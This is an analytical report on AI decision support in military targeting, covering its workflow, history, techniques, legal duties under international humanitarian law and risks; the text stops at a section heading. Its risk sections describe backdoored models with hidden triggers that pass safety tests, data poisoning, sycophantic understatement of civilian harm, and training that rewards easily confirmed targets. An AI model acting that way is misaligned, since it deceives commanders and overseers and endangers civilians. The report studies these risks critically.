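# AI decision support in military combat decisions: potential, risks and integration

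## What decision support systems do in military decisions

An AI decision support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses artificial intelligence to turn data into assessments, recommendations or options for a human decision-maker. Armed forces use them to sort intelligence, find and rank possible targets, draft plans and keep track of ammunition and transport. The best-known examples are the American Maven Smart System, Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender. A person formally makes the decision, but the software has often already selected the facts and determined how the options are presented.

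### One target, from first image to assessment

A hypothetical case shows how the work is divided. An army is fighting across a river, and shells have begun to hit its bridges. A disused brickworks behind the enemy's line may hold ammunition for the enemy's guns or shelter families from a nearby village.

| Stage | What the software produces | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | A flag on a satellite image: fresh wheel tracks, more trucks than last month | An analyst decides whether the change deserves a closer look |
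| Surveillance | Labels on drone video ("truck", "crate", "adult") and a machine translation of an intercepted call | The analyst decides where to point the drone and whether a linguist must check the translation |
| Identification | One file linking the video, the call and older reports, with the assessment "probable ammunition store" | An intelligence officer decides whether the evidence bears that out and what else could explain it |
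| Nomination and approval | A draft target file, a check against the list of protected sites, an estimate of civilian harm, a priority ranking | Staff officers decide whether to nominate the brickworks, a lawyer advises, and the commander approves or refuses |
| Choice of weapon | A list of units in range with suitable ammunition | An artillery officer picks the unit, the weapon and the time |
| Strike | A formatted fire order, which goes to the guns after approval | The officers in charge decide whether to fire or to halt because something has changed |
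| Post-strike assessment | A comparison of images from before and after, and a draft damage report | Analysts and the commander decide whether the strike achieved its aim, whether it harmed civilians and whether to strike again |

A target nomination is a proposal to consider a person or object for attack. The nomination that reaches the commander is based on several earlier outputs. If the software mistranslates a phone call, the error becomes evidence at the identification stage, and later one line in a file read by people who never heard the call.

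The civilian harm monitoring group Airwars describes a similar sequence in its fictional *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, with a man as the suspect. Software gives him a risk score of seven out of ten based on phone records, social media posts and camera footage. The analyst has three minutes to check the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the score. The story illustrates how one step leads to the next, but it is fiction by a critic of the technology and cannot show how often this happens.

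### The decision loop, the staff and the targeting cycle

US Air Force Colonel John Boyd described decisions in combat as a loop of four phases: observe, orient, decide and act (the OODA loop). Sensors and people collect information, staff work out what it means, a commander chooses, and units carry out the choice. The results then inform the next round. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), decision support systems contribute mainly to the first two phases, by parsing raw intelligence and assembling scattered data into a coherent picture. In the third phase, they can generate, evaluate and rank alternatives. Armed forces hope that this will help them complete the loop faster, as Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) report in their review of known systems, *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*.

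In larger formations, staffs support commanders through a set planning process. Its central product is the course of action, a candidate plan for the commander to consider. *Military Decisionmaking Process*, a US Army handbook, sets out the steps: receiving the mission, analysing it, developing, analysing, comparing and approving courses of action, and writing the order. When analysing courses of action, the staff wargames each one, working through how the enemy might respond and what its own side would do next. The process takes practice, and the U.S. Army's *Military Decision-Making Process*, a later handbook, is meant to reverse "negative" trends in how units plan during exercises. The human staff work with which any software must be compared is therefore uneven.

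For strikes there is a separate routine. The targeting cycle is the repeated staff process that runs from the commander's aims, through choosing and approving targets, to assessing the strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a statement of US targeting doctrine, divides it into six phases:

1. The commander sets objectives, priorities and limits.
2. Staffs develop possible targets and put them in order of priority.
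3. Planners compare the available weapons and other means against each target.
4. The commander decides, and the staff assigns forces.
5. Units plan their missions in detail and carry them out.
6. Staffs assess the results, which feed the next round.

Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), subordinate commands nominate targets for a prioritised list, and the joint force commander approves the list or delegates that power. The doctrine defines a "target" as something that performs a function for the adversary and that the force is considering for action. This label does not establish that an attack would be lawful, and the doctrine requires a separate legal assessment before any engagement. That assessment applies international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, which includes the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions in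 attack.

The pace of the targeting cycle varies widely. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that planners know in advance. For American air strikes, it takes 72 hours from guidance to execution, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Developing and nominating targets takes about 24 hours, and matching them with weapons, aircraft and crews takes another 30, with some overlap. The target list closes 36 hours before the aircraft fly. Staffs have done most of the work on that list in spreadsheets and slides, and an outdated copy can keep a site on the target list after someone else has moved it to the no-strike list.

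Dynamic targeting, which soldiers also call the "kill chain", handles targets that turn up too late for that process, usually within the current 24 hours. The brickworks could go through either process. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general standard of intelligence in both, but accept that a staff may know a dynamic target in less detail before the strike.

Military writers also distinguish three levels of war. Tactical decisions include whether a particular battery should fire at a particular brickworks. Operational decisions concern the campaign, such as whether ammunition stores matter more this week than railway bridges. Strategic decisions concern what the war is for and what the government will risk, such as whether to strike across an international border. In NATO's account, targeting connects the three levels by linking tactical actions to the strategic end state through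 operational objectives.

Nadibaidze and colleagues list simulations and early warning as possible strategic uses of the software, detecting and prioritising targets as operational uses, and real-time advice on weapons as a tactical use. When they finished their review in September 2024, most reported examples were operational or tactical, and they found few details of any strategic use.

### Six functions

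Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found no single clean definition of an AI-DSS in the literature. They propose six functions and describe an AI-DSS as performing all of them.

- **Ingest.** The software takes in sensor reports, imagery, logistics data, orders and even social media feeds, connects them, and keeps a knowledge base up to date in something close to real time.
- **Generate.** From that base it produces information suited to the user's job. An air defender sees incoming objects and the units able to intercept them. A logistics planner sees which units will run out of ammunition first.
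- **Enable.** Users build their own displays, reports and workflows, and can rearrange them when the situation changes.
- **Automate.** The software performs routine steps that follow a decision. Once a human has approved, Maven passes the target information and the fire orders to artillery units.
- **Share.** Other authorised users get all or part of the knowledge base, filtered by classification and by what each of them needs to know.
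- **Interface.** The system exchanges data directly with older ones, such as the software with which the US Army controls its artillery, so that nobody has to retype coordinates.

Only the second function is advice in the ordinary sense. The others move data, display it or carry out what someone has decided, and they account for much of the time that staffs hope to save. Errors in these functions can be harder to notice than a bad recommendation. For example, a filter that leaves a report about refugees out of the shared picture changes the decision on the brickworks, even though it recommends nothing.

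The CSET definition fits large platforms such as Maven but would exclude many narrower tools, including a program that only compares plans. Nadibaidze and colleagues use a broader definition and sort systems by whether their output describes a situation, predicts what may happen, or prescribes what to do, though one system can do all three. They also caution against reading too much into the word "support", because these systems can weaken the human role in a decision as well as strengthen it.

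### What the main techniques contribute

The brickworks case relies mainly on three techniques. One is computer vision, which finds objects in images. A model trained on many labelled images marks similar objects in new ones, typically with a box, a label and a confidence score. This lets a small team cover far more video than it could watch. The main weakness of computer vision is context shift, which occurs when the conditions of use differ from those in which a system was trained or tested. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a classifier trained on winter or European scenes that must find tanks in a desert. The confidence score is a poor safeguard because a classifier can give a wrong label a high score.

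Data fusion combines reports from different sources into one account of an object or event. The difficult part is association, which means working out which reports refer to the same thing. The truck in the drone video, the phone on the local network and the vehicle in last week's report may be one object or three. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a product from the American software company Palantir that combines satellite, radar and acoustic data, ships' identification signals and social media posts. According to Palantir, users can set rules that trigger an alert. Fusion allows data from one sensor to correct errors in data from another, but it can also make a single mistake look like agreement, for example when two entries in a file come from the same mistranslated call.

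Large language models learn which words tend to follow which from very large collections of text, and use those patterns to generate new text. In a headquarters, they translate, summarise, draft reports and let an officer question a database in plain English. They can also produce fluent statements with no basis in the data, called hallucinations. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would therefore limit them to narrow jobs, such as preparing versions of an order that partner nations are allowed to see.

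### From written rules to learned patterns

Wood and colleagues date decision support systems to the 1970s, when the software worked through complex decision trees that specialists had written by hand. In the 1980s the United States fielded the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems, which used expert systems (programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as rules).

Decision support systems next spread to logistics. In 1991, at the start of Operation Desert Storm, planners received the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which scheduled the transport of supplies and personnel and checked whether plans were feasible. Its developers had built the prototype in eight weeks. By an often-repeated estimate, DART had saved as much money by 1995 as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had spent on AI in the previous thirty years.

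A Pittsburgh company began developing the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool (CADET) for the US Army in 1996. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016), an account by its developers, explains that CADET expanded a rough course of action into a detailed battle plan and wargamed the plan to see whether it was feasible. The input was a sketch and a short written statement. The program broke each task into smaller ones, added the enemy's likely reaction and a counteraction, chose routes, assigned units, and estimated losses and fuel. It produced a synchronization matrix, a chart of which unit does what and when. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (2015) reports that this took about 20 seconds on an ordinary laptop.

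*Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) reports an experiment from the early 2000s that compared matrices produced by human staffs with ones CADET produced for the same five scenarios. The human matrices had taken roughly 16 person-hours each. CADET's were lightly edited, with changes to no more than 2 or 3 per cent of the entries. Nine serving officers, mainly colonels and lieutenant colonels, then graded both sets without knowing which was which, and the grades differed very little. The test was small, and because the officers judged the plans on paper, it shows what experienced planners find acceptable, not which plans would have worked.

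CADET and its predecessors ran on rules, and a rule-based program normally gives the same output for the same input. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a formula that computes an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, which a user who doubts the answer can check. Machine learning replaced many of these handwritten rules with training on data. This made it possible to search drone video for vehicles, a task for which nobody could write adequate rules. But even specialists often cannot follow how a machine learning system got from a particular input to a particular output, so the officers who use it have to judge it by its past performance.

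### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An AI-DSS produces information that a person must act on before anything happens. The distinction is clear in principle. Nadibaidze and colleagues add that decision support is not inherently part of a weapon, although forces are likely to use the two together.

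In practice, the difference between a decision support system and an autonomous weapon can be small. On Patriot and Aegis, one setting determines whether the system engages incoming missiles and aircraft automatically or leaves the engagement to the operator. If target-nomination software finds a target, writes the file, ranks it and picks the battery, and the fire order goes out as soon as an officer clicks "approve", only that click separates the software from a weapon that selects its own targets. An officer with two hours to review 40 such files has about three minutes for each.

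Nadibaidze and colleagues describe the worry that people in this position become "rubber stamps". Their approval still matters, because an officer can refuse and someone is accountable for the strike. But it does little to check the software unless the officer has time to review the recommendation, can see evidence that did not come through the same software, and is really free to refuse. The technical design guarantees none of these conditions, so the same program can be decision support in one headquarters and close to an autonomous weapon in another.

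### Relying on a system too much, too little or as far as it deserves

Automation bias is relying too much on a system's output, including following it when it is wrong. For example, software might label objects at a brickworks "ammunition crates", and an analyst might confirm the label even though the video plainly shows men unloading sacks of flour.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting a system's output when it is right, or distrusting the system more than its record warrants. For example, an officer might dismiss a correct warning that a clinic has moved in next door to the brickworks because the software mistook a tractor for a rocket launcher last month. Distrusting the system is therefore not always the cautious choice.

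Calibrated reliance means relying on a system as far as its accuracy in the case at hand warrants. Suppose a vision model identifies vehicles correctly in 90 of 100 test images, including 78 of the 80 daylight images but only 12 of the 20 night images. An analyst who knows only the overall figure will trust the model slightly too little by day and far too much at night, when it is wrong in two cases out of five. An analyst who knows the breakdown can accept most daylight labels and ask for a second look at the night ones.

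The second analyst has capability knowledge, which means knowing what a system can do, how often it errs and under what conditions. Militaries try to provide this knowledge through test and evaluation, the formal process of establishing how a system performs before and during use. Scoring these tests requires ground truth, the actual facts used to judge whether an output is right or wrong. For the brickworks, the ground truth is what the building actually held on the night of the strike.

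## Conceptual, technical and legal analysis of the benefits and risks

Much of the literature on AI-DSS consists of analysis by engineers, lawyers and philosophers, who reason from how the software works, what the law requires and how people tend to behave under pressure. Such analysis can show that a failure is possible, under what conditions it would occur and how large it would be under assumed figures. Only data on use can show how often the failure occurs in a real headquarters, how often an officer catches it in time, and whether the claimed benefits occur in practice.

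### The case for decision support

Governments expect a great deal of these systems. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) collects official statements from several of them. The US Department of Defense wants its leaders to make "better decisions faster". Under Japan's defence plan, AI should speed up decisions by 2027. A Russian text describes the welcome prospect of eliminating both uncertainty and the human factor.

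The most common argument for AI decision support is speed. A correct decision can come too late, for example if ammunition stored in a brickworks is moved before a strike is approved. Probasco and colleagues cite General Colin Powell's 40/70 rule, by which a commander needs at least 40 per cent of the relevant information before deciding and should not wait for more than 70 per cent. The argument assumes that the software shortens work that adds nothing to the judgement, such as copying coordinates from one program into another. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, object that some of the delay in targeting is useful because staff use it to verify information, raise doubts and make legal assessments. Whether speed helps therefore depends on whether a headquarters uses the time saved to examine the brickworks more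 closely or to nominate more buildings as targets.

AI can also help analysts deal with sensor data, which arrives in larger volumes than they can read. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) describe how filtering and flagging free people from manual review and leave them time for harder thinking. This benefit is lost if the software produces more than people can check, such as 400 files a day for a team that can study 40.

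Software can also find patterns that people miss, such as an unusual change in ship movements or financial transactions. It may flag a person because his movements and contacts resemble those of known fighters. This assumes that the pattern still holds in the new case and indicates what the staff is looking for. A taxi driver whose regular customers are militants, for example, will share many of their movements even if he is not a militant himself.

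Software does not tire, get angry or grieve, so it processes the four-hundredth image the same way as the first. This consistency is valuable if its answers are usually right. Tired analysts make scattered errors, which colleagues may notice because they disagree with one another, but a faulty model repeats its error on every similar image in every headquarters that runs it. Using a model also does not make the officers who review its output at night any less tired.

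The last argument is that AI could help protect civilians. Zhou, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, set it out in *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making* (2024). Software could gather open-source information on where civilians are and recommend the weapon and method of attack that would harm the fewest of them. It could recognise the emblems that mark protected sites, and map how infrastructure connects, showing a planner that the substation beside the brickworks supplies a hospital ten kilometres away. All of this requires good, current data on civilian life. Zhou and Greipl doubt that armed forces are investing enough in such data, and they find that tools built specifically to protect civilians are largely missing. They add that software cannot fix an unlawful targeting policy and would only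 help a force carry it out faster and more widely.

### Scope: what a system is for and where it works

In an April 2025 brief, CSET groups the weaknesses of AI-DSS under the headings of scope, data and human-machine interaction. Probasco and colleagues use much the same headings and supply most of the examples.

The most obvious failure of scope is context shift. Models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Software tuned to one dialect of Arabic is a poor guide to public mood across the Middle East. A model trained to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston may do badly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Operators can sometimes see the decline, but often the output keeps the same format and the same confident labels.

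*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, contrasts how trained models fail with how the handwritten code of the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems fails. Aegis and Patriot have had tragic accidents, but engineers could afterwards trace why a given input led to a given output. Nobody can reliably predict how a trained model will behave outside the conditions of its training. The difference matters most for learning from mistakes, because being able to explain the accidents afterwards did not prevent them.

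Using a system for prediction extends its scope further. Weather forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead, even though they draw on dense measurements and well-understood physics, which forecasts of human conflict lack. A program can use physical laws to compute where a ballistic missile will land, but not to forecast an uprising or an enemy's next move. Probasco and colleagues report a literature review which found that few tactical or operational models, other than those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. The US Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* argues that users deciding whether to trust a description of the present can consider the origin of its data and the system's record, but that these indicators help least when the output is a plan or a prediction.

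Some uncertainty would remain even with perfect data. After enough tosses, an observer can be nearly sure that a coin is fair and still be unable to predict the next toss. An enemy commander's choice is even harder to predict, because he is trying to surprise the forecaster. More computing power does not bring the Russian hope of eliminating uncertainty any closer.

The wording of a forecast can hide or reveal the evidence behind it. A system might display "there is a 90% chance of an uprising", or it might report that unrest followed in 90 per cent of past cases in which analysts observed the same three indicators. Probasco and colleagues prefer the second form because it encourages an officer to ask how many past cases there were and whether this one resembles them.

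Large language models can be used for so many tasks that nobody has tested most of them. Early demonstrations presented a single assistant that could identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, write courses of action and send commands to a drone. An officer who has found it reliable at summarising reports does not yet know whether its tactical advice is sound, yet the assistant accepts both kinds of request through the same interface.

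In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that training can aim a system at a slightly wrong goal. If developers reward a model for nominating targets that staff later confirm, it may learn to favour minor targets that are easy to confirm over important ones that are harder to confirm. If they reward agreement with doctrine, it may perform poorly against an enemy whose tactics the doctrine does not describe.

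### Data: stale, skewed, scarce or poisoned

A model's output can be no better than the records behind it. On 28 February 2026, a US strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 157 people. According to press reports and a documentary cited by Woodcock and Dorsey, analysts had known for years that parts of the relevant target database were out of date. Internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but a former analyst alleges that this often did not happen. The US Department of Defense had issued no official statement when Woodcock and Dorsey wrote in July 2026, so the cause of the strike and any role AI played remain unconfirmed. They argue that a fast system using an outdated database turns old errors into strikes sooner and leaves less time for someone to notice them, whether or not software mistook this school for a military building.

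Even current data can give a skewed picture. A unit with a poor radio link may be missing from the display, while a single busy sensor may dominate it. Some adversaries hide well or deceive deliberately, and people who post on social media do not represent the whole population. Data can also carry bias against particular groups. *Transcending weapon systems* (Klaus, 2024) mentions reports from drone warfare that biased data labelling contributed to attacks on people largely because of their apparent tribal affiliation. A model trained on such labels would reproduce the bias, but its output would look like a neutral measurement.

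War also provides few examples of the events that matter most. There have been at most some hundreds of uprisings to learn from, orders of magnitude fewer than the weather events available to forecasters. Armed forces conceal their rarest and most valuable equipment, so it appears least often in an opponent's training data. Simulations can provide the missing data for missiles or tanks, because engineers understand their mechanics and can test them. Simulations of decisions by groups of people mostly reproduce their designers' assumptions. Probasco and colleagues conclude that traditional intelligence work is more valuable when observations are this scarce, since an analyst can draw on a wider understanding of the case.

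An adversary can make the data worse on purpose. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe three forms of attack:

- **Data poisoning.** Someone corrupts the material from which a model learns. If an enemy plants enough images in which a certain roof marking appears on harmless warehouses, the model may learn to treat that marking as a sign of harmlessness. The enemy then paints it on ammunition stores. A test with images from the same collection would not reveal the fault.
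- **Manipulated inputs.** The model is sound, but the enemy feeds it false signals during operations, for example from decoys or spoofed sensors.
- **Hidden triggers.** Someone tampers with the model so that it behaves normally in tests and changes its behaviour when a particular signal appears. Some research suggests that such behaviour can survive standard safety measures, including tests by people who are looking for it.

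These attacks have worked in experiments with advanced commercial models, which makes them plausible in military systems. But this does not show that an adversary has carried one out against a fielded AI-DSS.

The usual remedy for thin data is to add more sources, but this also gives adversaries more ways into the system. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* describes a case in which US forces nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system with access to both signals intelligence and open sources led analysts to believe that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. CSET warned in 2023 that a force that discovers a compromise in one of its systems may no longer know which of its capabilities it can trust, and that this doubt could push leaders towards escalation in a crisis.

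Errors also accumulate when one program's output becomes another's input. For example, if a target file passes through five automated steps, each correct 95% of the time, all five will be correct for about 77% of files, assuming the errors are independent and nobody corrects them.

### Human-machine interaction: opacity and the framing of choice

Because trained models are opaque even to specialists, an officer who doubts a nomination often cannot find the step that went wrong. Asking a language model to explain itself may not help. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which models gave reasons that fitted the user's expectations but did not reflect how they had reached the answer. They also cite research showing that explanations can make people more willing to accept a wrong recommendation.

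A related worry is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to produce what the user seems to want. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system that understates expected civilian harm when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. A commander keen to strike would then get false reassurance when an accurate estimate matters most.

Software can distort a decision even when its output is accurate. Woodcock and Dorsey use the term "choice architecture" for how a system arranges information and options before a person decides. For example, a system might offer three ways to attack a brickworks, ranked by risk to friendly troops. Each option may be described accurately, but the list omits watching the building for another day and places the danger to a nearby village below the danger to the gun crew. The officer can still consider waiting or give the village more weight,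 but the system does not prompt either. Blanchard and Bruun add that such risks can follow from design choices, because an AI-DSS is meant to reduce a confusing battlefield to a few relevant features. This requires someone to decide in advance which features are relevant.

Automation bias, which researchers have measured in experiments, makes all of these faults more dangerous, as do organisational habits. CSET warns that a system's apparent ease of use may lead a headquarters to assign too few people to a decision or to rush it. Klaus describes how a faster pace becomes the standard, so that officers who want to stop and verify look obstructive and their colleagues may press them to keep up. He also expects staffs that seldom assess reports by hand to lose the skill, which would leave them helpless when the system fails.

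The effect could extend to the soldiers who carry out the plan. If software issues detailed orders on routes and targets, soldiers may follow the display even when they can see that it is wrong. Klaus contrasts this with *Auftragstaktik*, the German tradition of giving subordinates an aim and letting them choose the method.

### A worked example: screening 100,000 people

A seemingly accurate classifier can be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm. In a hypothetical case, software screens 100,000 people in a region, of whom 1 per cent, or 1,000, are combatants. It flags 90 per cent of the combatants (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves unflagged 95 per cent of the people who are not combatants (its specificity).

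| | Combatants | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 flags, or about 15 per cent, are right, because the two groups differ so much in size. Five per cent of 99,000 people is 4,950, far more than 90 per cent of 1,000.

The general formula follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence:

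share of flags that are right = (Se × p) ÷ [Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p) × (1 − r)]

Here Se is the sensitivity, Sp the specificity, p the proportion of combatants among those screened, and r the proportion of false flags that human reviewers remove, on the generous assumption that they never remove a true one. Without review, r is 0 and the formula gives 0.009 ÷ 0.0585, or about 15 per cent. If reviewers remove half of the false flags, r is 0.5 and 2,475 false flags remain beside the 900 true ones, so the share of combatants on the list rises to only about 27 per cent.

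Reviewers would have to remove 4,850 of the 4,950 false flags, or 98 per cent, for nine in ten of the remaining flags to be correct. At three minutes a file, one pass through the whole list takes more than 290 hours. Reviewers could also reject many files without being careful. If they rejected half of all flags at random, they would leave the share of correct flags at 15 per cent and remove 450 combatants from the list.

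The result depends heavily on p, the proportion of combatants among the people screened. If the same software screened people around a military camp where 20 per cent were combatants, about 82 per cent of its flags would be right. A force could test it there, be impressed and then use it in a town where 1 per cent are combatants. With the same code, sensitivity and specificity, only 15 per cent of its flags would be right.

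A single accuracy figure hides how often the software's flags are wrong. It classifies 94,950 of the 100,000 people correctly, so a vendor could truthfully call it 95 per cent accurate. Yet it wrongly flags 5 per cent of the people who are not combatants, and 85 per cent of its flags are wrong. When a report gives an error rate, as journalists have for Lavender, it matters which of these quantities the rate measures. A flag is only a proposal, and an army might use it to decide whom to watch, but the share of wrong flags becomes alarming when a flag is the main reason to attack.

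### Distinction, precautions and proportionality

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out the main rules on attacks. The rule of distinction requires parties to a conflict to attack only combatants and military objectives. The rule on precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but its *Law of War Manual* also covers precautions.

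These duties fall on people. According to Zhou and Greipl, the output of an AI-DSS can inform a legal judgement but must not replace it. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that practice may already be departing from that standard. From reports on Israeli operations since October 2023, they conclude that systems presented as harmless aids have become part of identifying, selecting and nominating targets. They argue that this can reduce or even exclude human involvement in legally significant decisions. Their reliance on second-hand reports about the systems limits how firmly the argument can be applied to a particular strike.

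The central danger for distinction is that a person accepts a false identification. In the worked example, an officer who approved attacks based on a flag alone would usually be attacking someone who is not a combatant, and the treaty requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. A mistaken attack is not automatically unlawful, because lawyers judge it by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. But Woodcock and Dorsey consider an error arguably reckless if it results from an institution using a database it knows is outdated. The same reasoning would seem to apply to a commander who knows that most of a system's flags are wrong.

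Speed causes the most trouble for precautions, since verifying takes time. Dorsey and Bo identify cognitive bias, system error and speed as factors that can distort oversight. Woodcock and Dorsey fear that if rapid approvals become normal, lawyers and commanders may gradually come to regard only brief checks as feasible, which would weaken the legal standard without anyone amending it. But AI tools can also raise the standard of what is feasible. A force with a tool that finds recent signs of civilian presence within a minute will struggle to argue that the check was impracticable.

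Proportionality is hard to automate for a different reason. A program can estimate how many people are likely to be in a building and how far fragments will travel, but it cannot derive from those figures whether the harm would be excessive, because the law provides no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage. Zhou and Greipl consider AI suited to well-defined problems, such as which type of weapon to use, and poorly suited to this kind of evaluation. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) goes further, warning that reliance on computational models may displace the judgement that proportionality needs and make civilian harm seem normal. Numerical estimates encourage staff to adopt a threshold, and staff who work to a threshold may stop asking whether the military advantage of each attack justifies the expected civilian harm.

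Accountability is an issue under all three rules. Blanchard and Bruun point to the "many hands problem", in which developers, data labellers, analysts and the commander each contribute to an outcome that none of them fully controls. Opaque software makes it harder to reconstruct who knew what. Legal responsibility still rests with people, but investigators may have trouble identifying who is responsible.

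### Whether legal review reaches decision aids

Article 36 of the same treaty requires states to examine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. This duty clearly covers autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun find it less clear whether it covers AI-DSS, especially components such as multi-purpose software. They report the ICRC's view that a decision aid counts as a means of warfare if it is built into a weapon platform, and as a method if it influences how forces use weapons. On that reading, target-nomination software needs a review, while a program that schedules food deliveries probably does not.

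Zhou and Greipl ask states to go beyond the disputed minimum and review every AI-DSS that forms part of decisions to use force, at least as a matter of policy. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the main US rule on autonomy in weapons, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems but not software that analyses intelligence or ranks targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive and require legal review of such software.

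A review designed for weapons would not suit an AI-DSS well. Engineers can repeatedly test where a new shell lands and expect the same results next year, but an AI-DSS's behaviour changes with every update to its model or data. Its effect on civilians also depends on how long officers have to look at each file. Zhou and Greipl therefore want reviewers to consider users' tendencies and the pressure for speed as well as the technology. Reviewers would then have to assess how a headquarters works, and repeat the assessment whenever that changes.

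### The reply that people err too

Defenders of AI-DSS answer that unaided targeting also has a poor record. *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*, a personal newsletter by benvanroo, summarises research by Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses on how civilian casualties happen. According to this second-hand account, Lewis repeatedly found misidentified people, outdated intelligence, incomplete observation of daily life around a target and bad estimates of damage. Software that handles information better could reduce these failures. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* notes that proponents expect fewer human errors and less civilian harm, but finds this expectation hard to reconcile with reports from Gaza.

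Woodcock and Dorsey reject the comparison between error-prone humans and more accurate machines, because people and software produce the outcome together. They are right that a model's test score should not be compared with an officer's record. But their objection leaves open whether military staffs harm fewer civilians with the system or without it. Answering that would require comparing a staff that uses the system with a similar staff that does not, on similar targets and with realistic time limits.

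Even if software makes target identification more accurate, it could endanger more civilians by increasing the number of strikes. If a staff without software strikes 100 targets and wrongly identifies 10 per cent of them, it makes 10 mistaken strikes. If software halves the error rate but triples the number of targets, the staff makes 15 mistaken strikes (5 per cent of 300). Whether strikes increase enough to have this effect depends on factors outside the software, namely the commander's policy and the number of lawful targets.

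The defence is therefore strongest when limited to tools that add a check the staff would otherwise skip, such as a search for recent signs of life in a supposedly empty building, and that are used under a rule that the time saved goes into verification. Few critics would object to that. Zhou and Greipl, who warn of officers acting as rubber stamps, recommend that users be able to check outputs against data from another source and have enough time to do so.

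### SIPRI's comparison with autonomous weapons

States have debated autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and some diplomats want to address AI-DSS in the same talks. Blanchard and Bruun compare the two kinds of system to see how much the earlier debate can help.

| | Autonomous weapon systems | AI-DSS used in targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the targeting cycle | Carrying out the attack | Several phases, from developing targets to assessing strikes |
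| Path from error to harm | Direct: the weapon attacks what it has misidentified | Indirect: a person accepts the error and acts on it |
| Legal assessment | People make it before they activate the weapon | People make it with the help of the output |
| Main legal concern | Whether users can foresee and control the effects | How far users may rely on the output |
| Review under Article 36 | Clearly required | Unclear |
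| International forum in June 2025 | A UN group of experts, established in 2016, and others | No dedicated forum |

The direct path, through an autonomous weapon, and the indirect path, through a target file, call for different safeguards. Limits on area, duration and target type can contain an autonomous weapon, and an operator may be able to switch it off. These measures don't help against a false target file, where protection depends on someone being able to question and reject it. One faulty database can put errors into hundreds of target files, so the indirect path is not necessarily safer just because a person reviews the files.

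According to Blanchard and Bruun, the risk of either kind of system depends on where it is used, what other equipment it is connected to, and the rules on who may authorise its use and how much automation they allow. An error in an empty desert endangers fewer civilians than one in a city. Linking the software to a gun's fire control removes a pause in which someone might object.

The report describes three diplomatic options. States could add AI-DSS to the talks on autonomous weapons, which have a decade of expertise but deliberately avoid singling out AI as a technology. They could open a separate process, which would take time and money and might produce a second set of rules that contradicts the first. Or they could leave AI-DSS within broad discussions of military AI, which are flexible but unlikely to produce detailed safeguards. The report recommends more research and recommends that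 states consider whether they need a dedicated process, but it does not claim that the comparison settles which option is best.

### Objections that do not carry over

Even "AI-DSS" may be too broad a category for a useful argument. Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one type of system often does not apply to another, and that debates should focus on a particular system and its task. They discuss both Palantir's platform, which combines many kinds of data, and Clearview AI, an American company that has offered its facial recognition to Ukraine. Clearview claims to hold 10 billion images of faces, including 2 billion from Russian social media. Critics question whether it may lawfully collect pictures from the internet, and its reliability is unclear. Neither objection applies to a program that schedules fuel trucks. Similarly, a classifier that marks vehicles in drone video has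 different faults from a system that generates text, which can hallucinate.

The same argument applies to claims in favour of these systems. Success in scheduling transport is no evidence that software can nominate targets, and a good vehicle detector does not show that a chatbot used alongside it is reliable. Large platforms make these distinctions harder because they combine many components behind one interface. A critic has to work out which component produced the output in question, and an officer in a hurry may not know.

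Secrecy limits this approach, and Wood and colleagues acknowledge that they had to infer some systems' likely uses and problems from public information. They also focus on the systems themselves, although they hold that the context and limits of use usually matter more to whether a use is permissible. The most widely applicable objections concern that context. For example, officers who receive more files than they can read have much the same problem whether a neural network, a handwritten rule or a spreadsheet produced the files.

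## Experiments on how people use machine advice
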